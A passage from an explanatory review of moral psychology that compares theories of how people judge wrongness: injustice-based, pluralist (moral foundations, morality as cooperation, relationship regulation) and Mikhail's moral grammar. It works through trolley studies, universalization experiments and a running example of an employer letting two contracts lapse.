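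Kürthy and Sousa objected that Royzman and Borislow hadn't measured injustice, which the model is about. They gave 301 Americans two stories each from a set of six, including the boxer, the break-up and an earlier version of Mark's decision. Participants said whether the act was morally wrong and whether the person had acted unjustly (half the questions said "unfairly" instead). In 591 of the 602 answers, they agreed that the person had put their own interests first. In 268 of these, they said they meant that the person was selfish. In the other 323, they said they didn't mean that, and they almost always saw no injustice either.

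Many people evidently distinguish putting oneself first from being selfish. Kürthy and Sousa suggest that in one ordinary sense "selfish" means putting oneself first in a way that upsets a fair balance, and in that sense the boxer isn't selfish.

Answers about injustice and wrongness were also correlated in all six stories. The phi coefficient, which is 0 when two yes-or-no answers are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly, was 0.42 for the break-up, 0.73 for the contracts and 0.85 for the boxer. But most participants saw no injustice in any of the stories, so the study provides little evidence about how people judge wrongness when they do see injustice.

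### Two versions of Mark's decision

For their second study, Kürthy and Sousa wrote fair and unfair versions of four of the stories and gave each of 888 people one version of one story. Mark's decision as described so far is the unfair version. In the fair version, Georgie and Pitt are his least experienced employees, and letting them go allows a struggling firm to become profitable. They suffer the same distress and need the same amount of time to find similar jobs in both versions.

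More people judged Mark's treatment of them morally wrong in the unfair version, as the model predicts. But the effect was modest, with a phi of 0.29 between the version and the verdict, compared with 0.63 for the break-up, 0.81 for a story about a chess player and 0.84 for the boxer. Changing the story also affected perceived injustice less in Mark's case than in the others. Perhaps some readers think an owner may always let a fixed-term contract lapse, while others think he should never do so just for money.

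Among readers of the same version, the odds of calling Mark's decision morally wrong were about 136 times as high for those who called it unjust as for those who didn't. The estimate is rough (95% confidence interval 43 to 425), but even the lower figure is very large. Once the researchers accounted for perceived injustice, the version had no significant effect. This fits the idea that the added facts changed readers' verdicts by making the decision seem unjust.

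This result is less conclusive because participants always answered the question about moral wrongness first. Someone who had just called Mark's treatment of his staff wrong may have called it unjust to be consistent, or because the two words meant much the same to them. Random assignment shows that the facts in the story affected the verdict, but not that they did so by giving participants an impression of injustice.

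In the other three stories, the version still affected people's judgments after the researchers controlled for perceived injustice. The unfair versions added an illegal punch, a dishonest chess player who tricks a naive opponent, and a girlfriend who leaves a considerate partner without explanation. People may object to cheating, deceit and coldness for reasons other than injustice, or a yes-or-no question may be too crude to measure how unjust these acts seemed.

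### Unjust but not wrong

A few participants called an act unjust but not morally wrong. In the first study, 12% did so for a trolley case with an undeserved death and 8% for the break-up. These answers could be mistakes, but if participants meant them, they contradict even the simple version of the model.

Kürthy and Sousa respond by separating an unjust harm from a person who is unjust in causing it. Suppose a careful driver hits a pedestrian whom nobody could have seen. The pedestrian didn't deserve to be hurt, so the injury may seem unjust, but the driver wasn't unjust to anyone. On the refined view, people judge a harm wrong when they perceive the person who caused it as unjust in doing so. Likewise, someone may think the death in the trolley case is unjust but that the person who caused it had a sufficient reason.

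The refinement deals with accidents, but it puts a good deal of moral judgment into a perception that is supposed to explain moral judgment. To see a person as unjust in causing harm, one must already think that the person is at least partly culpable and that no good reason justified the act. This makes injustice a doubtful candidate for a basic perception. Kürthy and Sousa think that separate mental mechanisms may deal with how people divide goods, how they punish and what procedures they follow, and they don't claim that injustice is a single simple thing. They also concede that their results may show only that "unjust harm" is a typical meaning of the English words "morally wrong".

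Royzman and Borislow (2023) disagree and defend their Database of Exemplars account, which they developed partly to explain how people can see a harm without seeing a wrong. They argue that the account is consistent with everything Kürthy and Sousa found, and that their own earlier experiments count against the deflationary model under several conceptions of what makes something unjust, or makes it seem so. They regard "wrongless injustice" as an established fact that a theory has to explain.

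The minority answers are too few and too ambiguous to establish that. But neither of Kürthy and Sousa's studies tested the refined claim, because their question about injustice could refer to either the outcome or the person. To test it directly, researchers could ask participants whether Mark himself was unjust in causing Georgie and Pitt's distress, put that question before the one about wrongness for half of them, and count how many still found nothing wrong with what he did.

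## The view that there are several basic moral concerns

In Piazza and colleagues' studies, ratings of impurity helped predict how wrong people judged an act to be, even after the researchers accounted for injustice and harm. Pluralists expect this result, which monists have to explain away.

One of the main arguments for this view is evolutionary. Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013) remark in *Moral Foundations Theory* that animals have no general-purpose organ of digestion, because those with more specialized organs did better. Similarly, our ancestors had to keep infants alive, deal with cheats and avoid infection, and a mind prepared for each task would have coped better than one that had to work everything out from a single principle. The argument makes pluralism plausible, but it doesn't establish how many basic concerns there are, and the best-known lists have between four and seven.

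### Moral foundations theory

Jonathan Haidt had worked with two anthropologists: Richard Shweder, who identified three themes in moral talk, and Alan Fiske, who distinguished four kinds of social relationship. Haidt couldn't merge the two lists, because Shweder's sorts what people say and Fiske's sorts how they deal with one another. So he and Craig Joseph, who studied ideas of virtue in different cultures, also read work on human values, universals of human behaviour and the beginnings of morality in other primates. They looked for concerns that recurred in moral codes and that biologists could already explain.

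Haidt and Joseph compared these concerns to the taste receptors on the tongue. Cuisines differ widely, but all have to please a tongue with the same five kinds of taste receptor. Haidt and Joseph chose five concerns, known in the theory as foundations.

| Foundation | Ancestral problem | Original trigger | Modern trigger | Typical emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting children | Distress in one's own child | Baby seals | Compassion |
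| Fairness | Gaining from partnerships | Cheating or cooperation | A broken vending machine | Anger, gratitude, guilt |
| Loyalty | Forming coalitions | A threat to the group | Sports teams, nations | Pride, rage at traitors |
| Authority | Getting on in a hierarchy | Signs of rank | Bosses | Respect, fear |
| Sanctity | Avoiding disease | Waste, sick people | Unusual sexual behaviour, immigration | Disgust |

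A foundation is a set of mental mechanisms that makes certain perceptions easy to learn. Graham and colleagues compare this to an experiment with young rhesus monkeys that had no fear of snakes. After watching a video of an adult monkey frightened of a toy snake, they feared the toy too, but a video of a monkey frightened of flowers did not make them fear flowers. Children may be similarly prepared to learn about rank. A girl in a traditional Hindu household often has to bow to her elders, and as an adult she will start to bow to a respected politician without thinking. A girl in a secular American home may never develop this response, though both began with the same foundation.

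The candidates for basic perceptions are therefore the impressions that the foundations help to produce. According to the theory, a wrong strikes people as specifically cruel, unfair, disloyal, subversive or sick, not just as bad.

In the same chapter, Graham and colleagues set out five criteria for a foundation. People must condemn others for violating it even when they aren't affected themselves. Their reaction must be quick and emotional. The concern must be widespread, although some cultures may suppress it. There should be evidence that people are innately prepared for it, such as infants or other primates showing something like it. There should also be an evolutionary model of how the concern benefited those who had it. A new candidate must also be distinct from the foundations already on the list.

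Fairness meets these criteria well. People everywhere gossip about those who take more than their share, and a child who gets less than another often shows displeasure within a second. Nobody has found a society where reciprocity doesn't matter. Infants notice unequal treatment. The biologist Robert Trivers had already modelled how returning favours could evolve. The weakest evidence comes from other primates, and some researchers dispute it.

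The theory's proponents never claimed that five was the final number. In 2007 they offered $1,000 to anyone who could show that the list needed another foundation or had one too many. Nobody won the full sum, but the proponents paid $500 for each of three suggestions: liberty, the avoidance of waste, and ownership. In 2012 Haidt proposed a sixth foundation, liberty, the concern behind anger at bullies and oppressors.

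In 2013 Graham and colleagues denied that equality was a foundation. They argued that equal shares are what fairness requires when everybody has contributed equally. In *Morality beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Mohammad Atari and colleagues used questionnaire data from 25 populations to split fairness into two foundations, equality and proportionality, the concern that people get what they have earned. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) They kept care, loyalty, authority and purity, their name for sanctity. Their list also has six foundations, but it doesn't include liberty.

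### Morality as cooperation

Oliver Scott Curry, in *What's Wrong with Moral Foundations Theory*, argues that the theory has theoretical and empirical weaknesses. He sees morality as a collection of biological and cultural solutions to the problems of cooperation that recur in social life. He identifies these problems using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The relevant games are those in which everyone can gain. Curry and his colleagues find at least seven types of cooperation in this literature and predict a kind of morality from each.

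| Situation | Solution | Moral rule |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives carry copies of the same genes | Help relatives when the benefit to them is large enough | Look after your family |
| People gain by acting together | Follow conventions, leaders and signs of membership | Be loyal to your group |
| One side can take a benefit and give nothing back | Cooperate with those who cooperate | Return favours and keep promises |
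| Rivals want the same thing, and one is stronger | The stronger displays its strength instead of fighting | Be brave and generous |
| The same contest, seen from the weaker side | The weaker gives way | Respect your superiors |
| Rivals want something they can divide | Bargain and split it | Share and compromise |
| Rivals want something that one of them already has | Leave it with the one who has it | Don't steal |

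The third row shows how this works. Suppose two neighbours can help each other with the harvest. Each would do best by accepting help and giving none, but if both try this, neither gets any help and both are worse off than if they had cooperated. If they meet repeatedly, they can solve this problem with a strategy called tit for tat, which is to cooperate at first and then do whatever the other did last time. Someone who cheats a neighbour using this strategy gains once and then loses that neighbour's help. According to Curry, this is why people feel that they ought to return favours, resent cheats and forgive those who apologize.

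This list has a clearer derivation than the five foundations, since Curry starts with the games and works out the moral rules from them. But game theory shows only that a strategy is advantageous. Curry further claims that people will see it as morally good, because he treats "morality" as the name we give to our cooperative traits. This could be false for some strategies, such as leaving a strong rival alone, which may be sensible without seeming virtuous.

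### How seven elements could make many rules

Curry and his colleagues argue that seven rules can cover everything that people consider right or wrong because the rules combine, like chemical elements, into "moral molecules". Seven rules can form 21 different pairs.

Queuing, one of the 21 pairs, combines the rule that people should divide what they all want with the rule that they should respect whoever had something first. Together, these suggest serving people in the order they arrive. Filial piety combines the special duty to one's family with respect for superiors, which yields a duty to respect one's parents. The researchers thought of a candidate for each pair and then found writers who described it as good.

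The seven elements can also form 35 combinations of three, 35 of four, 21 of five, 7 of six, and 1 of all seven. With the single elements and the pairs, this makes 127, or 2⁷ − 1, because each element is either present or absent and at least one must be present. An act can also violate an element. Mutiny, for example, combines loyalty among the crew with disrespect for an officer. If violations are counted, each element has three possible states, and the total rises to 3⁷ − 1 = 2,186.

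The arithmetic shows that a short list of elements can cover a wide range of moral concepts, but not that people form moral judgments by combining those elements. The researchers chose the examples themselves, and they admit that analysing concepts is not an exact science. A pair of elements also doesn't determine a rule. Family and division together produced gavelkind, the custom of dividing a dead man's land equally among his sons, while family and prior possession produced primogeniture, which favours the firstborn. The theory can explain either custom after the event, but it doesn't predict which one a society will adopt. If somebody found a moral rule that no combination could produce, the researchers would look for an eighth element. That is reasonable when they can derive the new element from a game, but otherwise they could keep adding elements to fit any rule.

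### Relationship regulation

Rai and Fiske (2011), in *Moral Psychology Is Relationship Regulation*, argue that people judge an act by whether it is right for the relationship between those involved, not by whether it is harmful, unfair or impure in itself.

Their list comes from Fiske's theory of relational models. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relational Models Theory*, Fiske first combined ideas about norms from Max Weber, Jean Piaget and Paul Ricoeur, and then explored the result among the Moose people of Burkina Faso. He distinguished four basic ways of relating to others, which correspond to the four standard scales of measurement.

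In communal sharing, people are either members of the group or not, just as a nominal scale sorts things into categories. Authority ranking puts people in order without measuring the distance between them, like an ordinal scale. In equality matching, people keep track of differences so they can even them out, which takes an interval scale. Market pricing compares unlike things using ratios, such as pay per hour, which takes a ratio scale. Rai and Fiske add a moral motive to each of these four types of relationship. Unity is the motive to protect the group and help members in need. Hierarchy motivates subordinates to obey superiors and superiors to protect subordinates. Equality requires even shares and favours returned in kind, and proportionality requires rewards and punishments that match what people have done.

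Most relationships involve more than one of these. In an example that Rai and Fiske take from Goldman (1993), two friends lend each other records freely, but one gives the orders when they work on something she knows more about. They split the cost of petrol equally, and when one sells the other a bicycle, they agree on the market price. Charging for a borrowed record would presumably offend, while taking the bicycle without paying would be theft.

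What people think is fair should therefore change with the relationship. Homans (1953) studied ledger clerks who found their pay acceptable except that people in less important jobs at the company earned the same. Rai and Fiske attribute this objection to hierarchy. Whether harm seems wrong should also depend on the relationship. Participants in one experiment accepted the beating of an insubordinate sailor more readily when the story took place in the 17th century, when such beatings were normal. Where people see no relationship, Rai and Fiske expect moral indifference. Their example is a report from the 1950s that Hopi children were allowed to catch and hurt birds. The Hopi knew that the birds suffered but weren't concerned. If the report is accurate, perceived suffering isn't enough to make an act seem wrong.

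The theory needs an independent way to tell which relationship people have in mind, or it could fit almost any verdict. For example, in a study of the ultimatum game, one player proposed how to split some money and the other could refuse, leaving both with nothing. Players who had won the right to propose by doing well in a quiz offered less than those who got it by chance, but their offers were not refused more often. Rai and Fiske suggest that hierarchy may explain this, and they ask for further studies. But a high score is also a kind of merit, so proportionality would explain the result just as well.

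### Mark's decision on the three lists

All three lists can explain why someone would object when Mark lets his two best workers go for a slightly larger profit, but they describe the objection differently.

On the original list of foundations, Georgie and Pitt's distress concerns care, and the poor return for their hard work concerns fairness. A reader who thinks of the firm as a team may also see disloyalty. In the 2023 revision, the complaint about their hard work falls under proportionality. Someone moved by equality would instead object that three colleagues stay while these two have to leave.

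On Curry's list, the main objection falls under reciprocity, because the two employees did Mark a good turn and he didn't return it. It doesn't obviously fall under what Curry calls fairness. In his account, rivals divide a resource according to their relative power, so equally strong rivals agree on equal shares, but Mark is much stronger than his staff. Respect for property even counts in Mark's favour, since he owns the firm. The distress matters only indirectly, because no element on the list is about suffering itself.

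Rai and Fiske would first ask how the people involved see the firm. If they see a job as only an exchange of work for money, Mark may owe nothing beyond fair wages. If they see him as a boss in the older sense, he has a duty to look after his staff, however well he paid them. If everyone there thinks of the firm as a family, even calculating what two of its members are worth may seem shabby.

Researchers could test this last difference by describing the firm either as one that hires strictly by the project or as one where the owner treats his staff as family, and then varying how hard Georgie and Pitt had worked. Rai and Fiske's theory suggests that effort would matter a great deal in the first firm and much less in the second. A list of foundations alone gives no reason to expect this difference.

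### Are the lists arbitrary?

Researchers who are all looking for the basic elements of moral judgment should find the same ones, but their lists differ in length and use the same words for different things. "Fairness" in the original moral foundations theory is largely what Curry calls reciprocity, while Rai and Fiske think fairness means something different under each of their four motives. Loyalty and purity are separate foundations in moral foundations theory, but Rai and Fiske treat both as forms of unity. FeldmanHall, Son and Heffner (2018), in *Norms and the Flexibility of Moral Action*, list fairness, altruism, trust and cooperation. They think a single mechanism, reciprocity, supports all four, and they grant that one could add other norms, such as respect or justice. This disagreement invites the objection that the criteria are so loose that each group can defend whatever list it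 started with. Landy and Bartels (2018), in *A Taxonomy of Moral Concepts*, add that researchers had rarely checked such lists against the way ordinary people group moral violations.

Graham and colleagues accept that their critics needed explicit criteria, so they drew up the five. They also argue that an open list is normal in science. The psychologist Paul Ekman began with six basic emotions and later thought there might be as many as 17, but nobody concluded that fear and anger weren't basic. Millions of objects orbit the sun, and astronomers count only some of them as planets. Similarly, Graham and colleagues try to identify the concerns that best explain moral disagreement, without claiming that there are no others. They see the lists by Rai and Fiske and by other pluralists as compatible approaches to the same phenomena.

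This is a good defence of leaving the list open, but a weaker one of the five foundations chosen. When Graham and colleagues applied their own criteria, they found no evidence of sanctity in infants or other primates. Yet their list included sanctity and left out ownership, even though they report that concerns about ownership arise everywhere and seem to have precursors in how animals guard territory. The split between equality and proportionality is more encouraging, because it shows that data can overturn a decision about the list. The questionnaire and cross-cultural studies test whether the proposed dimensions are distinct.

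The other lists also involve choices. Curry counts the strong and weak sides of one contest as two elements, but someone else might have counted them as one. The four scales of measurement give Rai and Fiske a principled reason to stop at four, but they still have to leave some things off the list. They treat honesty and kindness as qualities that make someone a good partner in any relationship, and they need a further principle to explain why helping a friend's enemy is a betrayal.

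The pluralists' lists of basic perceptions can't all be right. Pluralists can agree that there is more than one basic perception and still disagree about every item. If disgust at incest is a response to a threat to the family's unity, as Rai and Fiske believe, then purity isn't a basic perception, even if it is useful to measure it separately.

### What the lists leave out

Each list has trouble with some ordinary wrongs. When Abby kicks a dog because she dislikes it, care, one of the original five foundations, covers the case. None of Curry's seven problems does, because the dog is not a relative or, as far as we know, a partner or rival. Rai and Fiske have to assume that people who object feel some bond with the dog. The original five foundations don't obviously cover a trespasser who damages nothing, but Curry's rule about possession would.

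A more serious omission is that none of the lists includes agency or intention. Graham and colleagues say that a broken vending machine can trigger the fairness foundation, since it takes a dollar and gives nothing in return. People may well get angry and kick the machine, but few would seriously say that it did wrong. So a foundation can be triggered when there is no wrongdoer, and something else must distinguish this annoyance from a moral verdict.

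Pluralists also take intention into account. Graham and colleagues cite a study by Young and Saxe (2011) in which intent mattered a great deal when people judged assault, but much less when they judged incest. They take this as evidence that care and sanctity work differently. Rai and Fiske say that people judge intentions, among other things, but they also describe relationships in which responsibility extends beyond the person who acted. A family may feel tainted by what one member did, and people hold superiors responsible for what their subordinates do.

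A defender could say the lists describe what people care about, and that working out who did what, and why, is a separate process that serves all these concerns. This seems right, but it means a list of concerns can't produce a verdict by itself. Suppose Mark had meant to renew both contracts, but a fault in his payroll software had let them lapse while he was in hospital. Georgie and Pitt would be just as upset, and their hard work would have earned them just as little. Most people would want him to put it right, but few would say he had wronged them.

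## The view that intuition applies rules to the structure of an action

Whether Mark wronged Georgie and Pitt depends on what they lost, but also on whether he or his software let their contracts lapse. John Mikhail, a legal scholar at Georgetown University, built a theory of moral intuition around facts of this kind. He thinks the mind breaks an action into causes, effects and aims, much as it breaks a sentence into subject, verb and object, and then applies rules to the result.

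Some of the basic perceptions would then not be moral in themselves. Battery, for instance, is a wrong, but it consists of ordinary facts: one person touched another harmfully, knew it, and did not have consent. An observer could notice each of these facts before judging whether the act was wrong.

### The analogy with language

Mikhail (2007), in *Universal moral grammar*, modelled the theory on Noam Chomsky's linguistics. An English speaker notices at once that "the dog brown barked" is wrong, but may be unable to say which rule it breaks. People also judge moral cases they have never come across. They can't have memorized a verdict for each, so Mikhail argues that the mind must contain rules and concepts that can produce verdicts for any number of new cases.

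People often can't state these rules either. In a 2007 study by the biologist Marc Hauser, Mikhail and others, most participants failed to give a justification that could account for their verdicts on trolley cases. This result fits the idea of unconscious rules, but it fits equally well with Haidt's view that people find reasons for their intuitions afterwards.

Mikhail's second argument, from "the poverty of the moral stimulus", is about learning. Parents tell children not to hit, but few explain the difference between a harm used as a means and one that is only a side effect. Mikhail reasons that if children still come to judge by such distinctions, part of the knowledge must be innate. He also notes that young children consider intentions when they judge acts and that murder is almost universally prohibited, but he claims only "modest support" from the evidence as a whole.

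Hauser allows for cultural differences by supposing that each society sets certain parameters. Chomsky holds that English and Italian follow the same underlying principles, even though English requires a subject in a sentence such as "it is raining" and Italian doesn't. Similarly, all societies might restrict killing but differ over whom the restriction protects.

Mikhail's theory is much more about what the mind computes than how. He takes this distinction from the vision scientist David Marr, who separated the problem a system solves from the steps it takes and from the hardware that carries them out. Two calculators can both add correctly using different chips and procedures. Likewise, a brain scan alone can't show which rules connect a story to a verdict.

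### From a story to a verdict

A typical trolley story doesn't mention battery, means or side effects, so the listener has to supply them. On Mikhail's account, the mind does this in several steps. It first puts the events in order and works out which caused which. It then marks effects as good or bad, counting a death as bad and the prevention of a death as good.

Next, the mind works out what the agent intended. Unless there is evidence of malice, it assumes that the agent was aiming at the good effect. Anything the agent had to cause to achieve that goal counts as a means, and any other foreseen effect counts as a side effect.

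The rules apply only after that. One forbids battery, which is knowingly or purposely making harmful contact with someone who hasn't consented. Another forbids homicide. The principle of double effect can justify an act that these rules would otherwise forbid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains that it may be permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. In the version Mikhail uses, the act must not be wrong in itself, the agent must intend only the good effects, the good effects must outweigh the bad ones, and there must be no better alternative.

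The table applies these steps to two cases. In the first, a bystander diverts the runaway trolley from five people towards one, as in the experiment by Malle and colleagues. In the second, he pushes a large man off a footbridge so that the man's body stops the trolley.

| Step | Diverting the trolley | Pushing the man |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | He throws the switch, the trolley turns, and it hits one person | He pushes the man, who falls, and the trolley hits him and stops |
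| Causes | The turn saves the five and also leads to the one death | The collision with the man saves the five and kills him |
| Good and bad effects | Five people live and one dies | Five people live and one dies |
| End | Saving the five | Saving the five |
| Means | Turning the trolley | Pushing the man into its path |
| Harmful contact | A side effect | Part of the means |
| Rules | Double effect justifies the contact and the death | Double effect can't justify the battery |
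| Verdict | Permitted | Forbidden |

The same number of people live and die in the side-track and footbridge cases, so the verdicts differ only once the mind works out whether the one person is a means of saving the five. That person is a means only in the footbridge case, because the five would die if the footbridge were empty, whereas turning the trolley would save them even if the side track were empty.

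Philosophers have objected that the bystander on the footbridge doesn't need the man to die. He only needs a heavy body in the trolley's way, and would be glad if the man survived. The ban on battery avoids this objection because the bystander does intend to push the man into the trolley's path, which is battery even if he doesn't intend the death.

These rules are precise enough for a computer to apply. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) formalizes several versions of the principle in a logic that can represent beliefs, intentions and obligations, and reports successful simulations of scenarios that psychologists had used with human participants. The simulations show that the principle can produce the verdicts, though people might reach the same verdicts in another way.

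### Three trolley cases in 42 countries

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) ran the largest test of the pattern, reported in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*. They used the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars that also offered three classic trolley cases in ten languages. About 70,000 people responded to all three, with at least 200 from each country. For each case, they saw pictures of two possible actions and answered the question "What should the man in blue do?"

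Two of the cases were diverting the trolley (Switch) and pushing the man (Footbridge). In the third, Loop, the side track leads back to the five people, so diverting the trolley saves them only because it hits the one person and stops. On average across countries, 81% of participants chose to sacrifice one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries.

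The levels varied a good deal. Americans, for example, were much more willing to sacrifice one person than Chinese or Japanese participants were. Awad and colleagues also found that more people endorsed the sacrifice in societies with higher relational mobility, where people can form new relationships more easily. The correlations were 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. The researchers suggest that endorsing a sacrifice makes a person seem less trustworthy, which is riskier where friends are hard to replace.

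The sample was far from representative. Among the roughly 20,000 participants who answered questions about themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had a college education. The same order in every country is therefore good evidence that national culture doesn't easily change the pattern, at least among young, educated internet users. It is weaker evidence about people who live in small villages or rarely go online.

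The order of the cases by approval supports moral grammar, but the approval rates are a problem for it. If the grammar forbids pushing the man, about half the participants endorsed an act it forbids. Mikhail could appeal to the linguists' distinction between competence and performance, since people who know a language still make mistakes in speaking it. But half is too many to explain as mistakes. It seems more likely that many participants felt that pushing the man was prohibited but decided that saving five lives outweighed the prohibition. In that case, the grammar produces an intuition but doesn't always determine the final verdict.

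Footbridge also differs from Switch in two ways, because the bystander uses the man as a means and uses physical force on him. Loop helps separate these, since the one person's body stops the trolley but nobody touches him. The average fell by 9 percentage points from Switch to Loop and by another 21 from Loop to Footbridge. On the simplest reading, using someone as a means accounts for less than a third of the difference between Switch and Footbridge. That may be too low, because many people find it hard to say whether the death in Loop is intended. In an earlier experiment, the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues found that the share was about half. Either way, the distinction between means and side effects doesn't explain the whole contrast.

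### Where the analogy is weakest

In lecture slides, Mikhail (2017) describes moral judgment as computational, unconscious, inaccessible to introspection, innate and shared by all humans. Several critics focus on the claim that it is innate. Prinz (2007), in *Is Morality Innate?*, accepts that people everywhere have moral rules but finds the evidence for an innate moral faculty unpersuasive. Martin (2012), in *Against the Linguistic Analogy*, argues that either people lack the innate rules and concepts that the theory ascribes to them, or a grammar is the wrong model of moral thinking.

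People raised together disagree about morality more, and change each other's minds more often, than we would expect if moral rules developed as a grammar does. People who grow up speaking the same dialect agree on whether nearly any simple sentence is grammatical, and no argument will persuade them that "the dog brown barked" is correct. But siblings who grow up in the same house can disagree about abortion or about pushing the man, and sometimes one of them changes the other's mind.

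A defender can reply that people may share rules and still disagree about the facts, such as whether a fetus is a person. Hauser's parameters also allow for variation, so the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* classes the linguistic analogy as a hybrid of innate and cultural factors. But parameters that differ between societies can't explain why members of the same family disagree.

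Mikhail's claim about structure does not depend on his claim about innateness. Children might learn the distinction between means and side effects from experience and still apply it without noticing. The criticisms therefore do little to weaken the steps in the table, but they leave open how people come to follow them.

### A rule or a learned aversion?

Greene explains the trolley cases differently. He thinks harming someone at close quarters sets off an automatic emotional response, while slower reasoning favours saving more people. His evidence includes brain scans of people judging stories about violent acts. In *Any Animal Whatever*, Mikhail replies that all 25 stories describe well-known crimes or civil wrongs, and 22 of them describe battery or intentional homicide. The scans may therefore show how people react to acts they have already recognized as battery.

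In *Moral Cognition and Computational Theory*, another paper from 2007, Mikhail adds that simple counterexamples defeat Greene's account. A surgeon cutting into a patient would be one, since the surgeon harms someone at very close range but we don't object because the patient consented.

The psychologist Fiery Cushman, who worked with Hauser and Mikhail on the 2007 study, proposed an alternative in 2013 that doesn't set emotion against reason. It draws on two learning methods that computer scientists have described. One method predicts what each action will lead to and picks the action with the best outcome. The other assigns a value directly to each action based on how it has turned out in the past. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may keep pressing it after eating its fill, because it has come to value pressing the lever whether or not it expects food.

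Pushing people has usually led to tears and punishment since childhood, but throwing a switch hasn't. The value people have learned to attach to each action would therefore count against pushing the man but not against diverting the trolley, whereas predicting the outcomes would favour saving the five in both cases.

Cushman and colleagues tested for such an aversion by asking people to perform harmless versions of violent acts, such as shooting the experimenter with a fake gun or hitting a plastic pipe under his trouser leg with a hammer. Participants' blood vessels constricted more when they did these things than when they watched someone else do them or made similar movements that didn't mimic violence. Participants knew that nobody would get hurt, and watching would have brought the same injuries to mind, so they seem to have been reacting to the action itself.

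In other studies, people rated how upset they would be to perform acts such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife. Those who were more upset by the thought of these acts were also more likely to condemn sacrificing one person to save several, even when the two tasks were two years apart. Distress at harmful outcomes, such as seeing a football player break his leg, predicted this condemnation weakly or not at all, so aversion to doing harm is evidently different from concern about suffering.

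Cushman extends the idea to means and side effects. Someone who pushes the man has to adopt "harm a person" as an intermediate goal, which has usually turned out badly. But the mind can react to that goal only after recognizing that the harm is a means. Cushman's account therefore depends on much of the analysis in Mikhail's steps, and the two accounts differ mainly on whether people then apply a prohibition or feel a learned aversion.

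An experiment could help decide this. Cushman predicts that pushing someone with the hands, a typical way to hurt people, will seem worse than pushing them just as hard with the buttocks. A rule against battery doesn't distinguish between the two. He left testing this prediction to future research.

### When people set a rule aside

Both accounts have difficulty explaining rules that people are willing to suspend. Most of us think it wrong to jump a queue, but we don't mind if someone steps up to the counter to ask for a spoon. *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, by Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues, reports six studies with 2,541 participants. People departed from the literal meaning of a rule depending on how valuable they thought the rule was and what they thought of the person's character. So people sometimes need a moral appraisal to apply a rule. Mikhail could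 answer that these rules were explicit, whereas his are unconscious, but people still need some way to decide on exceptions and to judge situations for which they have no rule.

Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, propose that people sometimes judge an action by asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. The answer depends on how many people would do it if they thought it was allowed, not on what would happen if everyone did it. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but becoming one isn't wrong, since everyone already feels free to and most people don't want to.

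Levine and colleagues put this into a formula for the probability that someone will judge an act acceptable:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ[U(0) − U(nᵢ)] + β))

Here U(n) is everyone's total wellbeing if n people do the act, and nᵢ is the number who would do it if they felt free to. The parameter τ sets how strongly a difference in wellbeing affects the judgment, and β is a general leaning towards one answer. If β is 0 and τ is 1, the probability is 50% when universal permission leaves total wellbeing unchanged, and about 12% when it lowers total wellbeing by 2 units.

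In one experiment, 608 participants considered a case in which John is on holiday at a lake where 20 people fish. A new hook would let him catch far more fish. If fewer than three people use it, no harm results, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out. John knows that nobody else will use the hook. In one version, the others don't want more fish. In the other, they would all like to use the hook but have decided not to because they worry about the fish. In the first version, 76% of participants found it acceptable for John to use the hook, compared with 44% in the second, although he would do no damage in either.

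The formula predicts this difference, but a perception of unfairness might too, because in the second version John profits from other people's restraint. When Levine and colleagues offered participants several explanations of why his behaviour in that version was wrong, 86% accepted "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad", but 56% also accepted that it was unfair. Only 25% accepted that it harmed someone. Imagining that everyone is allowed to do something may be one way people discover that it is unfair.

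A further experiment ruled out that participants simply copied the other fishermen's norms. In both versions, the others refused to use the hook because they were committed to traditional fishing. Yet 93% of participants found using the hook acceptable when no amount of fishing could hurt the stock, compared with 51% when too many hooks would destroy the stock.

Not everyone judges in this way. When participants considered several different numbers of interested fishermen, 55% always found John's action acceptable, 18% never did, and 27% changed their answers, mostly when the number became dangerous. Levine and colleagues therefore present universalization as one mechanism among several.

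In imagined bargaining, a related operation, people ask what everyone affected would agree to if they could negotiate. Customers in a queue would probably let someone go ahead of them to ask for a spoon, since this delays them by only a few seconds and they might want the same favour another day. They would be less willing to let him order lunch for ten. Unlike universalization, which gives everybody the same permission, a bargain can take account of one person's urgent need or compensate another for waiting.

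Levine and colleagues think the two are related, and one of their results fits both. They changed the story so that John ran a tour boat and wanted to use a motor oil that would kill the fish if everyone used it. He would have lost nothing himself if the fish died, yet participants found his action less acceptable when the fishermen wanted the oil too (42%, against 71% when they didn't). People evidently considered everybody's interests, as a fair bargain would require. But adding up everyone's wellbeing leads to the same answer, so this experiment gives no separate evidence that people imagine a negotiation.

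Either operation could take a lot of thought. Imagining a world without queues requires working out what each person would do while expecting everyone else to do the same. *How do People Universalize?* compares people's judgments of queue-jumping with models that use shortcuts to reduce this effort. If people take such shortcuts, universalizing may sometimes be quick enough to feel like an intuition.

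### The rules and the two contracts

Mikhail's steps apply easily to Mark's decision. The extra profit is his end, and replacing Georgie and Pitt with software is his means. Their distress is a side effect, since he would make just as much if they were happy to leave.

This analysis is clear but settles little. Mark doesn't touch or kill anyone, so the bans on battery and homicide don't apply, and there is no forbidden act for double effect to justify. One could add a rule from contract law, one of the fields Mikhail draws his cases from. But the obvious rule is that an employer may let a fixed-term contract run out, and readers who object to Mark's decision usually know that already.

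One could also borrow the condition that the good effects must outweigh the bad. Someone would then have to decide whether a small profit outweighs two lost jobs, because the principle includes no scale for comparing them. It also doesn't specify whether hard work should count.

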